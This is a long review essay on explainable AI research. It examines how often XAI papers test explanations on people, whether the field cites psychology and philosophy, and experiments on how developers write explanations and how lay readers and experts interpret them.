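Keane and colleagues also cite a much lower figure, 5%, from Adadi and Berrada's 2018 survey of 381 XAI papers. Later writers describe this figure in different ways. Keane and colleagues say it is the share of papers that evaluated interpretability. Nauta and colleagues say it is the share that evaluated their method and quantified its relevance. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, says it is the share that explicitly focused on a deeper evaluation. None of these is the share that tested explanations on people, since the 5% might leave out a paper with a short user study near the end and include one that only computed scores.

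### Why the percentages differ

| Count | Papers counted | Number | Share with a test on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wells and Bednarz | Explanations of reinforcement learning | 25 | 32% |
| Keane and colleagues | Counterfactuals | 117 | 31% |
| Nauta and colleagues | New methods at 12 conferences, 2014–2020 | 312 | 22% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | Explainability papers at three conferences, 2023–2025 | 617 | 11% |
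| Suh and colleagues | All XAI papers found in Scopus | 18,254 | at least 0.7% |

The last row differs from the rest mainly because of the unread papers. Its denominator is also much broader, because Scopus covers every discipline. A search for XAI there will return papers in which, say, chemists use SHAP to find which properties of a molecule predict its toxicity. Suh and colleagues accept that such research may not need a test on people, since specialists can check the discovery directly. They think these papers are a small minority but haven't counted them.

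The gap between 22% and 11% is harder to explain. The two counts differ too much to show that researchers now test on people half as often as they used to. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method. Their 12 conferences included several on web search and data mining, where researchers may have easier access to users, as well as CVPR and ACL, where Moshkovitz and colleagues got figures close to 20% from their small samples. The subject has also changed. About 19% of the papers from the three machine learning conferences were primarily about mechanistic interpretability, where researchers may have no user in mind.

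Individual counts show no sign that the share of papers with user studies is increasing. Nauta and colleagues found that it stayed at around 20% from 2016 to 2020, while the share with a quantitative evaluation rose slightly and the share with only anecdotal evidence fell. So researchers were evaluating their methods more often, but were not testing them on people more often. Keane and colleagues thought the share with user studies was falling among papers on counterfactuals because the number of new papers was growing so fast. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues report a growing focus on human-centred work in healthcare, but the number of user studies can rise without their share of papers rising.

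All the conference counts leave out the conferences where user studies are most common. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the branch of computer science that studies how people use technology, routinely run experiments on people. Neither Nauta and colleagues nor Moshkovitz and colleagues included the main HCI conferences, as Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge. This omits a lot of work. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) searched eight databases chosen for HCI and information science, and reviewed 100 articles with user studies.

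If a researcher presents a new attribution method at NeurIPS without testing it on anyone, the conference counts would record it as untested, even if an HCI group tested it on loan officers two years later. This has certainly happened with popular methods. Rong and colleagues report that user studies examined attributions such as SHAP and LIME more often than any other type of explanation. It probably happens much less with obscure methods, since few people would bother to test somebody else's variant of a counterfactual algorithm.

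Whether to count HCI papers depends on the question. The 2017 complaint was about AI researchers, so machine learning conferences are the right place to check it. A hospital deciding whether to show its doctors saliency maps has no reason to exclude evidence from HCI conferences.

### How good the studies are

These percentages count a paper with a badly designed user study the same as one with a well-designed study. Many of the studies have serious problems, including poor reporting of who took part. Of the 128 papers that Suh and colleagues credited with a human evaluation, 13 did not report how many people took part and three gave only an approximate number. Many others did not report what expertise the participants had or whether they knew the authors, so readers can't tell whether the participants were, for example, nurses or the first author's colleagues.

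Suh and colleagues also found many studies that recruited college students to judge explanations meant for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues rejected 18 healthcare papers for a similar reason. Their example was people without medical training evaluating a system for predicting breast cancer.

Stefanowski describes a survey in which 148 students and research staff chose the best explanations of how a neural network recognised animals in photographs. Their background seems to have affected the result. Overall they preferred a method called ProtoPNet, but those with no experience of XAI preferred one called ACE. A researcher who had asked only XAI colleagues would have chosen the method that newcomers liked less. The survey measured preference, not understanding, so it doesn't show which method would have helped either group more.

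Studies that recruit real experts tend to be small, because experts are scarce and busy. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, Wagner and Schlippe (2026) cite a review in which studies of explanations for medical images had 8.3 participants on average and 21 at most. Wagner and Schlippe found two larger studies, one of which included people who weren't medical professionals. Small studies can reveal that an explanation is confusing, but they provide only weak evidence that it works. Suppose eight radiologists try a system with and without explanations, and six do better with them. If the explanations made no difference, and each radiologist was equally likely to do better either way, six or more would still do better with them about 14% of the time.

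The questions participants are asked can be as weak as the samples. Suh and colleagues describe evaluations that only asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable. Others asked them to choose between the new explanation and an obviously worse one, with grammatical errors or faulty logic, a test that any competent method would pass. Rong and colleagues found that many researchers wrote their own questionnaires, and that some measured trust with a single statement, such as "I trust the system's recommendation".

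Even asking people neutrally how satisfied they are may not reveal much. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) used an assistant that taught people chess concepts, and concluded that most explanations, good or bad, make users more satisfied. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), 200 people tried to predict the decisions of a simulated AI from explanations that ranged from 55% to 100% correct. Their own ratings matched how well they predicted only when the explanations were completely correct. People most need their sense of understanding to be reliable when they don't know whether an explanation is completely correct, and in practice they seldom know.

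Because of these problems, the percentages overstate how often researchers have learned anything useful about the people they want to help, though it's hard to say by how much. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues found 119 healthcare papers that reported an evaluation with users and met their other conditions. They kept the 82 (roughly 70%) that had relevant participants and adequate reporting, but researchers could meet both criteria and still ask leading questions.

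### Testing and the audience

The counts are good evidence that most XAI papers at machine learning conferences do not test their explanations on people. Nauta and colleagues found no user study in 78% of papers, and Moshkovitz and colleagues found none in 89%. Neither count supports the stronger claim that researchers never test on people.

It is less clear how many of the untested papers are at fault. Miller and colleagues accepted that a computed score can be enough for a method at an early stage, and none of the counts separates early methods from finished ones. The best evidence of a fault is probably the 33% of papers in which Nauta and colleagues found only anecdotes, with no test on people and no computed score. Some of their authors argued that their models were interpretable by design, but a model can be simple in form and still too large for anyone to follow.

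Researchers who rely on computed scores without checking them against people can end up optimising for something people don't want. Designers of counterfactual methods generally assume that an explanation is better if it changes fewer features, and many score their methods accordingly. Keane and colleagues describe a series of studies by one German group that tested this assumption. Participants rated counterfactuals that changed two or three features much better than those that changed only one.

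The counts are much less informative about whether researchers build for the wrong audience, because most record only whether people took part, not whether the explanation was meant for them. Nauta and colleagues come closest to measuring this. Of the papers with user studies, 23% tested the explanation with domain experts in a real application, or about 16 of the 312 papers. The other user studies used lay people and simplified tasks. Lay people can be the right audience, as when an explanation is meant for loan applicants, but volunteers who judge an invented application have no loan at stake.

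Stefanowski cites a review of recent XAI papers in which 97% contained the claim that explanations serve users, although most did not include a user study. If that is accurate, the problem is that researchers say they are writing for users and then don't check, not that they openly write for each other. But "users" could mean developers in some of those papers, and an untested explanation may still suit its readers.

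Conversely, researchers can test an explanation and still be building for people like themselves. Wells and Bednarz observe that most of the papers with user studies in their review presented explanations that only experts could follow. One of these papers presented DQNViz, a tool that displays what a game-playing system does during training. The designers tested the tool on three deep learning experts, so a count would include the paper among those with a human-subject study. Experts were the right audience, because the tool was meant to help developers improve the system's training, but these three were not very independent judges because they had already helped develop it.

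## Citation studies of the use of psychology and philosophy

Counts of user studies don't show whether XAI researchers ignore the sciences of human explanation, because researchers can run a user study without having read any psychology. Miller and colleagues checked reference lists instead, and found that five of the 17 papers cited a suitable article. Checking thousands of papers by hand is impractical, so citation studies automate a cruder version of this check. Researchers collect papers on a subject, label each one with a field such as "psychology", and count how often papers in one field cite papers in another.

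### The map around 2017

Abdul, Vermeulen and colleagues (2018) published the study closest in time to the accusation, *Trends and Trajectories for Explainable, Accountable and Intelligible Systems*. They picked 289 core papers about explanation, partly from their own knowledge and partly by keyword search, and used Google Scholar to find 12,412 papers that cited them. They then mapped the core papers without using ready-made labels, placing two papers closer together when more of the later papers cited both, so research communities that are often cited together appear near each other.

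Research on recommender systems, software agents and context-aware devices (which respond to things like the user's location) formed a close group. Interpretable machine learning and algorithmic fairness had developed mostly on their own. Interpretable machine learning also had few links to older AI research on explanation, including work on expert systems and case-based reasoning. Abdul and colleagues acknowledge that the old methods may be obsolete or may address different problems, but suggest that the newer researchers may have neglected the past. That could have kept them from finding psychology research, since two of the five papers with a suitable citation in the 2017 count were about case-based reasoning.

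Abdul and colleagues write that XAI "does not appear to be strongly informed by Cognitive Psychology". They found a similar distance between psychology and interaction design, which struck them as curious because HCI regularly borrows from other disciplines. Interaction designers are the specialists Cooper wanted to put in charge of software. Although their research appears to draw little on psychology, the map linked it strongly to evaluation, which Abdul and colleagues take as a sign that interaction designers tend to run user studies.

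The map is weak evidence of how far apart machine learning and psychology were. Abdul and colleagues drew the boundaries between communities by eye, although a clustering program gave largely consistent results, and they didn't quantify the links between the two fields. They also added core papers on topics they had expected but not found, including the psychology of explanation, so that topic's position on the map depends partly on which papers they chose.

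### What computer scientists cited by 2022

*Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature* (Jacovi, 2023) uses a much larger set of 5,199 XAI papers, assembled in December 2022. The papers came from keyword searches, other people's reading lists, and the citations of papers already in the set. Semantic Scholar, a free database of academic papers, supplied the field labels. Jacovi warns that the set probably misses many papers, may cover 2022 only partially, and is biased towards computer science, influential papers, and papers that describe themselves as XAI.

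In this set, XAI papers from computer science cite XAI papers from psychology more often than the reverse. The pattern is reversed in medicine, where XAI papers overwhelmingly cite computer science. The psychology result is hard to reconcile with the idea that computer scientists ignore psychology. But Jacovi reports only the ratio between the two directions, which would be the same for 60 citations against 40 as for 6,000 against 4,000. The psychology papers are also themselves about AI, so a computer scientist could cite a dozen experiments on trust in AI advice without encountering any research on how people explain things to each other.

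Jacovi's lists of the most cited works are more useful here, because they include works from outside XAI. Ten works receive 32% of the citations that computer science XAI papers make to philosophy. "Contrastive Explanation" comes first with 6.4%, so computer scientists were citing philosophy on the idea that Miller and colleagues most wanted them to adopt. The concentration of citations suggests that many of them know little philosophy beyond a few standard works. Some concentration is normal, since Jacovi finds that outsiders to a field generally cite a narrower range of its papers than insiders do.

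In psychology, by contrast, the top ten works receive only 6.6% of the citations. This could mean that computer scientists read widely in psychology, or that the label covers a mix of different kinds of work. The list itself gives reason to suspect the second.

### Mislabelled papers

Two of the ten "psychology" works, *A unified view of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* and *When Explanations Lie*, are about methods for computing feature attributions. In social psychology, "attribution" means the way people assign causes to behaviour, so a program that labels papers by their wording could easily confuse the two. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), who used Semantic Scholar labels to study natural language processing in *We are Who We Cite*, report that the program behind those labels uses only titles and abstracts and identifies the field correctly 86% of the time.

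The philosophy list has similar problems. Two books on causality by the computer scientist Judea Pearl account for 9.1% of the citations to "philosophy". An article on how people pick out causes, co-written by the psychologist Denis Hilton, is also on the list but belongs under psychology.

Judging by their titles, only four of the ten psychology works are about how people explain things. The rest include a statistics primer and a dispute over software that predicts reoffending. Jacovi made a similar list for XAI papers that are themselves from psychology, and nine of the ten works on it are about how people explain things. The tenth is the paper on gradient-based attribution again. Both lists rely on the same labels, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Computer scientists seem to go to psychology for research on explanation less often than psychologists in XAI do. However,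 seven works on the psychologists' list tie at 1.0%, which suggests that each had only about three citations, so a handful of papers could have produced the whole pattern.

A more serious problem is that Semantic Scholar labels Miller's survey of social science research as computer science. The survey is among the ten computer science works that computer scientists in XAI cite most, with 0.4% of their citations to their own field, which they cite far more than psychology. If XAI papers divided their citations among fields as NLP papers do, with about 82% going to computer science and 2.6% to psychology, Miller's survey would have roughly a dozen times as many citations as the most cited psychology paper. A citation study that goes by field labels would count none of these as use of psychology, although the survey's purpose was to summarise social science research for AI researchers.

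### Research areas instead of fields

Cunningham and Greene (2024), in *Knowledge Transfer, Knowledge Gaps, and Knowledge Silos in Citation Networks*, avoided some of the labelling problems by using citations to group the papers. Their study is not an independent check on Jacovi's collection, because they started from it. They added papers with citation links to more than one paper in the set, which gave them 20,604 papers and 306,668 citations. A program then sorted the papers into research areas by which papers they cited and which cited them.

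The areas that were long-lived and central to the network between 2000 and 2010 came from computer science, statistics and psychology. Cunningham and Greene treat these as the foundations of XAI and conclude that recent areas draw on them only to a limited extent, which varies by topic. Computer vision areas relied more on topics that had recently become central than on the foundations. In fairness research, areas on hate speech and gender bias cited the methodological foundations less than an area on discrimination did.

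How serious a finding of "limited" citation is depends on the measure. The study divided the number of citations from one area to another by the number of possible pairs of papers. The median area has 50 papers. If every paper in a recent area cited exactly one paper from a psychology area of that size, the score would be 2%, even though every one of those citing papers might have passed the 2017 test, which required a single suitable citation. The conclusion covers statistics and interpretable machine learning as well as psychology, and new papers in any subject tend to cite recent work.

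Cunningham and Greene use "silos", the word in their title, for the areas with the fewest links to the rest of the network. None of the five they list is psychology. The five include the diagnosis of COVID-19 from chest images and research on soil and water emissions. Researchers in these areas apply XAI and machine learning in other disciplines and are cut off from most XAI research of any kind. Cunningham and Greene also looked for pairs of areas with fewer links than their content would predict. One pair was research on outlining tumours in medical images and an area whose typical words include "explanations", "mental models" and "understanding". Doctors are the likely readers of explanations for such images, so this gap is at least relevant to the accusation. But it is one of twenty in their table, and most of the others have nothing to do with psychology.

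### Ceremonial citation

Even a correctly labelled citation may be ceremonial, meaning that researchers cite a work to show they know it but would have done the same research without it. Suh and colleagues found possible examples. Of the 253 papers they read, 11 cited the 2017 paper by Miller and colleagues, and six of those 11 (55%) included a human evaluation, almost the same rate as among all the on-topic papers they read (54%). Citing the complaint therefore made no visible difference to whether researchers tested their explanations on people. With only 11 papers, however, the true rate could be from about 23% to 83%, and some of the five without a human evaluation may have cited the paper for what it says about contrastive explanation, not for its advice on testing.

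Identifying ceremonial citations of psychology requires checking whether the cited research changed the design of the method. Miller and colleagues tried to record this with their score of 2, but the later citation studies have no equivalent score.

Some evidence suggests that much of the borrowing is shallow. In *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024) write that the philosophical debate about explanation "has rarely been connected with XAI". They argue that both fields moved from logical deduction towards statistical explanation and independently reached some of the same ideas, such as the relation between explanation and understanding. They compare the histories of the two debates but don't count references, and they name several earlier papers that did connect them. Still, their view is compatible with Jacovi's figures if many of the papers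 that cite "Contrastive Explanation" mention it only in a single sentence of the introduction.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Incomplete Bridge*, describe the same risk in research on language models. A researcher who knows psychology only superficially may keep returning to a few famous theories because they are familiar, whether or not they fit. The researcher may also stretch a concept too far, for instance by treating a model's varied output as if it were human creativity.

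### Is XAI unusual?

In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research* (2019), Frank, Wang and colleagues found that early AI papers cited philosophy heavily, while modern ones mostly cite mathematics and computer science. Their short summary of the work, *evolution of AI* (2019), mentions a "diminishing reliance on psychology and cognitive science". XAI researchers who don't read psychologists may simply have picked up the habit from the field that trained them.

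NLP is a good comparison because it too has an obvious partner field outside computing, linguistics. Wahle and colleagues examined about 77,000 NLP papers and found that only 7.6% of their citations went to linguistics. Psychology received 2.6%, about five percentage points below its average share across the 23 broad fields in the study. The diversity of NLP's citations, measured as the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields, fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, while the average across fields rose slightly over roughly the same period.

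For a more direct comparison, Jiang and colleagues examined 3,962 papers about language models from six leading AI conferences and a journal, nearly all published in 2023 and 2024. They found that 1,006 (25%) cited at least one psychology paper. In the 2017 count, the figure for XAI was 29%, under a rule that was much stricter in one respect, since it accepted only research on how people explain things or attribute causes. That count covered only 17 papers, so the true XAI figure could have been anywhere from 10% to 56%, which is too wide a range to rank the two fields. These results don't suggest that XAI researchers cited psychology less often than language-model researchers did.

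Insularity may also affect HCI, the computing field best placed to pass on what psychologists know. Chen (2024), in *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So*, studied papers from three major HCI conferences between 2010 and 2020 and found that a shrinking share of the citations to them came from outside HCI. Unlike the other measures, this one concerns who cites HCI, not whom HCI researchers cite. Chen notes that the share could fall even as outside interest grows, if HCI itself grows faster.

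XAI researchers' limited use of psychology is typical of computing, but that is only a partial defence. Users of a translation program can often see that a translation is bad, whatever its designers know about linguistics, but a loan applicant who misreads an explanation may never find out. XAI researchers therefore have more reason than most to learn how people understand explanations, either from psychologists or by running their own tests. Ignorance of psychology matters most in the many XAI papers that also have no user study.

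### How far the claim holds

In 2017 the claim was roughly right about machine learning researchers. Of the 17 on-topic papers on the workshop's list, five cited suitable research, 11 cited none, and one cited an article that Miller and colleagues couldn't find. Abdul and colleagues started from a different set of papers and also placed XAI some way from psychology. Both studies give only rough evidence, and "ignored" is too strong because about three in ten papers on the workshop's list cited such research.

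By the end of 2022, XAI researchers had cited Miller's survey so often that, as a group, they must have heard of the work in psychology and philosophy. How many of them used it is unknown, and the newer counts of XAI papers don't measure this. Moshkovitz and colleagues asked 20 questions about each paper, none of them about psychology or philosophy. Suh and colleagues have put off scoring the papers in their count for social science, partly because they find the 2017 rule unclear about which computer science papers count as suitable sources.

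A better rule would have to track the ideas a paper uses as well as its citations. One researcher might cut an explanation down to two causes because Miller reports that people prefer a short selection, and cite Miller but no psychologists. Another might cite three psychologists in the opening paragraph but then present forty attribution scores. A count of citations to psychology would credit only the second researcher.

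## Experiments on how developers write explanations and how others read them

Cooper's thesis predicts that developers who have to explain a system to somebody outside their field will write for people like themselves and not notice. Reference lists can't test this, but an experiment can, by asking developers to write an explanation for a given audience. Other experiments give the same explanation to readers with and without technical training. If training made little difference to how people read explanations, developers could safely follow their own taste.

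### An eye test explained to nurses and patients

In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) had 194 graduate students explain an imaginary medical device. The device screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, by grading a photograph of the eye from 0 (no disease) to 4 (severe). Nurses or volunteers would use it at mobile clinics or in patients' homes. The students received a trained image model and some data, and had about eight hours to write a general account of the device, like a handbook, and an explanation of a single result.

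The participants were taking a course on software engineering and machine learning, but few were beginners. About 63% had worked as data scientists in a job, an internship or research, and 51% had similar experience as software engineers. Nahar and colleagues consider them typical of developers early in their careers.

In the first experiment, 124 students received one of six versions of a policy to follow. The short policy was a sentence from the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* that asks for plain-language documentation and clear explanations of outcomes. The long one added a list of specific requirements. Each came with one of two purposes (preserving people's dignity, or helping people and AI work together) or with none. The students chose which readers to write for, and their marks didn't depend on whether they had followed the policy. The next semester, 70 other students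 received the long policy and earned marks for following it. They were told to write the handbook for nurses or volunteers and the explanation of a single result for patients.

The wording of the policy had little effect. Students tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their version asked them to. They rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although they were asked to in the first sentence of every version. In the first experiment, 98% of the explanations of single results included the eye photograph with highlighted pixels or regions, often without explaining how to read it. More than half of the handbooks reported statistics such as Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that few nurses would find useful.

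Nahar and colleagues then judged only whether nurses could understand the handbooks and whether patients could understand the explanations of single results. They thought 88% of the patient explanations in the first experiment required knowledge of machine learning. With marks at stake, compliance rose for most requirements, but this figure fell only to 86%. Even with marks at stake, just 47% of the students gave a way to report misuse or harm, and 20% said what personal data the device had used. The only kind of fault that became significantly less common was ignoring the setting in which people would use the device, and most of that improvement was in the handbooks.

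One of the worst explanations was a SHAP chart whose features were numbered positions in the network's internal encoding of the photograph, such as "image_embedding_973". Neither a patient nor an engineer can use this chart, since nobody knows what position 973 stands for. Another student printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers. Nahar and colleagues found faults this basic in 7% of the explanations for patients and about 12% of the handbooks, and these explanations weren't suited to developers either.

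One of the best explanations stated that the scan showed proliferative diabetic retinopathy, described the abnormal blood vessels that grow in this disease, and warned that they can lead to blindness. It ended with "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist." It covered what the result means and what to do about it, but not how the model reached it. The clinicians whom Nahar and colleagues consulted wanted less information than even the good explanations contained. They would have dropped the highlighted photograph or replaced it with reference pictures of the disease at each stage. If the clinicians are right, many students served their patients poorly by including any XAI method.

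The reading-level result is striking, but it is probably the least informative number in the study. The long policy required language that a US eighth-grader, aged about 13, could read. Only four of the explanations for patients met this standard, and no student met it in both documents. But 67 of the 124 students in the first experiment had the short policy, which doesn't mention a grade. The test is also crude, because the Flesch-Kincaid formula that Nahar and colleagues used measures only sentence length and syllables per word. It gives the summary just described a score of roughly grade 11, which would fall to about grade 8 without the three words that name the disease.

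### Why the students wrote what they wrote

The course may explain some of the result. Before the assignment, students had 160 minutes of lectures, two readings and an 80-minute lab on explainability and transparency. These touched on the needs of different readers but dealt mostly with technical tools, including LIME and Anchors, which looks for parts of an input that are enough to determine the output. When the students explained single results, 63% used Anchors and 19% used LIME. The explanations were also homework, so the only certain reader was an instructor who had just taught those tools. Students might well have worried that submitting three sentences of medical advice would lower their mark.

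The students also had no access to clinicians or patients, and no instruction in how medical staff talk to patients. A developer at a company that makes such devices would probably know more about both. But Nahar and colleagues point out that most projects have nobody trained in explaining AI to lay people, and that these students had heard more about explainability than many working developers have.

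The two experiments differed in more than enforcement. The second group took the course in a different semester, and the assignment specified their readers. Both changes could have affected what they wrote. This matters more for the rise in compliance than for the explanations' intelligibility, which barely changed despite the extra help.

The researchers judged intelligibility themselves, without ratings from nurses or patients, so a study of whether developers misjudge patients depends on what other academics think patients can follow. They were better prepared than the students, because they had interviewed regulators, medical professionals and people with diabetes, and had attended diabetes conferences over two years. They concede that this background may have made them harsher than the average user. Two raters independently coded 40 of the documents and agreed almost perfectly, but the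 paper numbers its research questions inconsistently, so it isn't clear whether they were coding intelligibility or compliance with the policy.

Patients will clearly not understand "image_embedding_973", so there is no need to test it on them. The problem is less obvious in documents like the photographs with highlights but no caption, which made up almost half of the explanations for patients. A patient might assume the bright patch is the diseased part of the eye, and could be right. Showing the documents to twenty patients would have settled how much the missing caption matters.

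The experiment also can't separate the effect of technical knowledge from that of inexperience at writing for patients, because nobody without technical training did the same task. History students, perhaps with a technical assistant to run the software, might also have written too much and forgotten to say what the patient should do next. The developers knew the technology well in general, but not this particular system, because they had only just received the model.

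The students' written reflections are better evidence about the mechanism. Almost all the students complained that writing in plain language was hard, and one objected that engineers should work on "actual systems" instead of documentation. They rarely mentioned difficulty knowing what a patient or nurse would want explained. In other words, they thought they had the right content and were having trouble with the vocabulary. Many in the first experiment also claimed to have met requirements they had plainly missed. This is close to what Cooper described, and Nahar and colleagues cite his book when they discuss it.

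A few students with the same training and the same amount of time wrote suitable explanations, so technical knowledge doesn't make it impossible. The study is good evidence that developers who get only a written rule will usually write explanations for readers who know machine learning. It is weaker evidence about XAI researchers, whom Miller and his co-authors accused in 2017, because those researchers mostly invent methods, and a method such as LIME can be used in a good handout or a bad one.

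### Three robots and their commentaries

To find out how much training changes the reading of an explanation, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 83 online workers who reported no knowledge of programming or AI. The two groups had similar ages and levels of education. Participants imagined that they were stranded on another planet and depended on robots to fetch food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots that made exactly the same moves and differed only in the commentary:

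- One robot's commentary gave a reason for each move in everyday language.
- Another's only announced the move, for example "I will move right".
- The last robot's consisted of unlabelled numbers.

The numbers were Q-values, the control program's estimates of how much reward each available move will eventually bring. The program picks the move with the highest Q-value. Someone who recognised the numbers could work out which move the program favoured, but not why it had come to favour that move. The students had recently sat exams on the type of learning that produces Q-values.

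Participants ranked the robots on how understandable, intelligent and friendly they seemed, how much confidence they inspired, and whether they deserved another chance after failing. They also explained their rankings in writing. The robot that gave reasons came first overall, and the AI students and online workers did not differ significantly in how they ranked it. The students' odds of ranking the robot with the numbers higher were about twice as high as the workers', and almost nine times as high for understandability. The workers viewed the robot that announced its moves more favourably than the students did.

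Even the students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but they rated the robot that displayed the numbers as the more intelligent of the two. Many thought the numbers would help them find faults. One wrote that this robot would be "the most useful one to debug" if only they knew what the numbers meant. Only a few worked out what the numbers were. Some of the online workers were impressed because the numbers made no sense to them. One explained, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". The workers valued the announcements for confirming that the robot was doing what it said it would do.

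This fits the accusation quite well, because technical training led the students to see a debugging tool in numbers that the workers found impenetrable. A developer who relied on that reaction would overrate numerical displays. But the students differed from the workers mainly in their second choice. The students' favourite was the robot that gave reasons in plain sentences, so if they had built what they liked best, the workers would have ranked it highly too.

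The rankings couldn't capture whether the sentences, their favourite, were accurate. A separate program, trained to produce plausible reasons, wrote them as if a person had made the moves and was thinking aloud, and nothing guaranteed that these were the control program's reasons. The numbers were faithful to the control program but almost useless.

The study recorded participants' impressions but didn't test whether they could predict a robot's next move or find a fault. Students on an AI course also differ from online workers in more than their knowledge of AI, such as in how much they use technology, and Ehsan and colleagues could not assign people to a background at random. The data are older than the publication date suggests, since an earlier version of the paper, *The Who in Explainable AI* (2021), appeared before ChatGPT. It would be harder now to find young adults who have never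 used a chatbot, though using one doesn't teach people technical concepts such as Q-values.

### Charts for novices and experts

Experiments with more common explanations give mixed results. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, tested three of them on ten novices and ten machine learning experts, using a program for building models without writing code. The three were SHAP, a chart of how the model's output changes with a single input, and a measure of how much shuffling an input's values worsens the model's performance.

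Novices rated the charts higher than experts did, and the experts complained that the explanations were incomplete and lacked detail. This is the opposite of what we would expect if such charts suited only people with technical training. But the difference in ratings was not statistically significant (p = 0.082), and with only 20 people it could easily be chance. Most participants managed to produce and analyse each chart, though only 80% did so with SHAP, the hardest. Abarca and colleagues don't give separate success rates for novices and experts, which would have been more useful than the ratings because a novice may be content with a chart if they don't know what is missing from it.

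The survey *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a 2023 study by Zöller and colleagues in which 36 people with different backgrounds used a system that builds models automatically. Only the machine learning experts came away understanding the learning process better. That isn't necessarily a failure, because how a model learns is mostly a developer's concern. The participants who were experts in other fields were more interested in a simplified model that imitated the whole system.

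Two very small studies suggest that familiarity with explanation methods makes explanations easier to read. *XALIGN* (2026) tested a visual tool that shows feature attributions alongside rules extracted from the model. Participants who knew XAI could connect the two fairly easily, but a meteorology expert who was used to working with data and unfamiliar with these methods found the link less intuitive. Every participant still found it hard to see why the model had made a given prediction. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), which had seven participants, lay people said they understood SHAP charts much better with explanatory text written for their situation. The experts could read the charts directly and gained little from the tailored text.

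*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested the effect of added text on a larger scale. Each of 128 people recruited online saw seven explanations, including SHAP and LIME charts and a heatmap of a circuit board, once alone and once with text written by a language model. On a five-point scale, the text raised their self-rated understanding of how the model worked from 3.61 to 3.96, and their trust in its prediction from 3.76 to 4.01. The gains were largest for people with the least experience of XAI, as one would expect if the charts alone require knowledge that lay readers don't have.

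The measure of experience is doubtful, though. About 59% of the participants said they used XAI tools at least once a week, which is hard to believe of a general online sample. Many probably thought the question was about chatbots. Also, 53 of the 128 participants failed at least one attention or honesty check, although excluding them did not change the conclusions.

The text for the circuit board also went beyond explaining the chart, by reporting that such heatmaps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in an earlier study. That gives people a reason to trust the system even if they can't read a heatmap. And Truss and colleagues didn't ask any questions with right and wrong answers, so the text may have made people feel they understood without helping them understand.

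The best evidence against the importance of technical background is *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024), which measured actual understanding. In the study, 149 people checked whether a program had correctly labelled internet comments as toxic, with LIME highlighting the ten words in each comment that had mattered most. They also rated their own expertise in AI, machine learning and explanations, and answered a personality questionnaire. How well they understood the system was related only to their age and their openness, a personality trait, and not to their experience with AI.

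This result may be less general than it looks. The explanation for one sarcastic comment was mainly a single highlighted swear word, which people can understand without knowing any machine learning. A table of log-odds would be much harder to follow. The study also recruited from the general public without looking for people who build models, so it probably included few of them and provides little evidence about how developers differ from other people. It does suggest that a method from machine learning can suit lay people when the features are things they already understand, such as words.

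*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many of the contradictions between XAI studies may come from differences in what participants know. It found little direct evidence for this hypothesis, since most studies don't report enough about their participants' knowledge of AI, of data analysis and of the subject. These are different kinds of knowledge. A radiologist who knows nothing about SHAP may recognise immediately that a highlighted region is irrelevant to the diagnosis, while a developer who reads the highlights correctly may miss this.

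Some researchers have simulated different kinds of readers instead of recruiting them. In *XAI-ARENA*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate explanations while playing a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user. It gave the lowest ratings for simplicity and clarity when playing the end user. But the instructions for that role described someone with no technical background who just wanted something clear and simple, so the low ratings are close to what the model had been told to produce. The researchers also asked 48 people to rate some of the explanations, and their average ratings followed a similar pattern to the model's. However, the researchers did not divide these people by role, so the comparison doesn't show that real end users differ from real developers in the way the simulated ones did.

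### Satisfied readers

Most of these studies rely on ratings, but Shymanski and colleagues also measured performance in their chess experiment. An assistant recommended moves in practice puzzles. One group got only the recommendations, a second also got empty explanations, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got useful ones, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn" (a fork attacks two pieces at once). Everyone then solved test puzzles without help and rated how satisfied they were.

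The results don't support the paper's claim that most explanations, good or bad, make people more satisfied. The three groups did not differ significantly in their satisfaction with either the practice or the assistant. Those who received no explanation were, if anything, slightly more satisfied. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the explanations annoyed people by blurring the rest of the screen whenever they appeared.

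They did find that people rated empty and useful explanations about equally, both for satisfaction and for how much they explained. With only 32 and 35 people in those two groups, the survey could have missed a moderate difference. But test puzzle scores, which rewarded speed and few mistakes, averaged 0.129 after useful explanations and 0.102 after empty ones, a statistically significant difference. The group without explanations averaged 0.110, which was not significantly worse than the group with useful ones. These averages leave out 163 of the 371 attempts at test puzzles, because people had not finished, had taken more than five minutes or had made more than ten mistakes.

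The researchers wrote explanations of chess moves by hand, not explanations of how a model works, so we can conclude little from the experiment about SHAP or saliency maps. But it illustrates a problem for developers who want to check whether they have misjudged their readers. A developer who gave these players the two kinds of explanation and compared only how happy each group was would have found no reason to prefer the useful kind.

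Asking people to predict what a model will do is a harder test, but even that can mislead. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, some participants predicted the simulated AI's decisions accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the decisions were based on.

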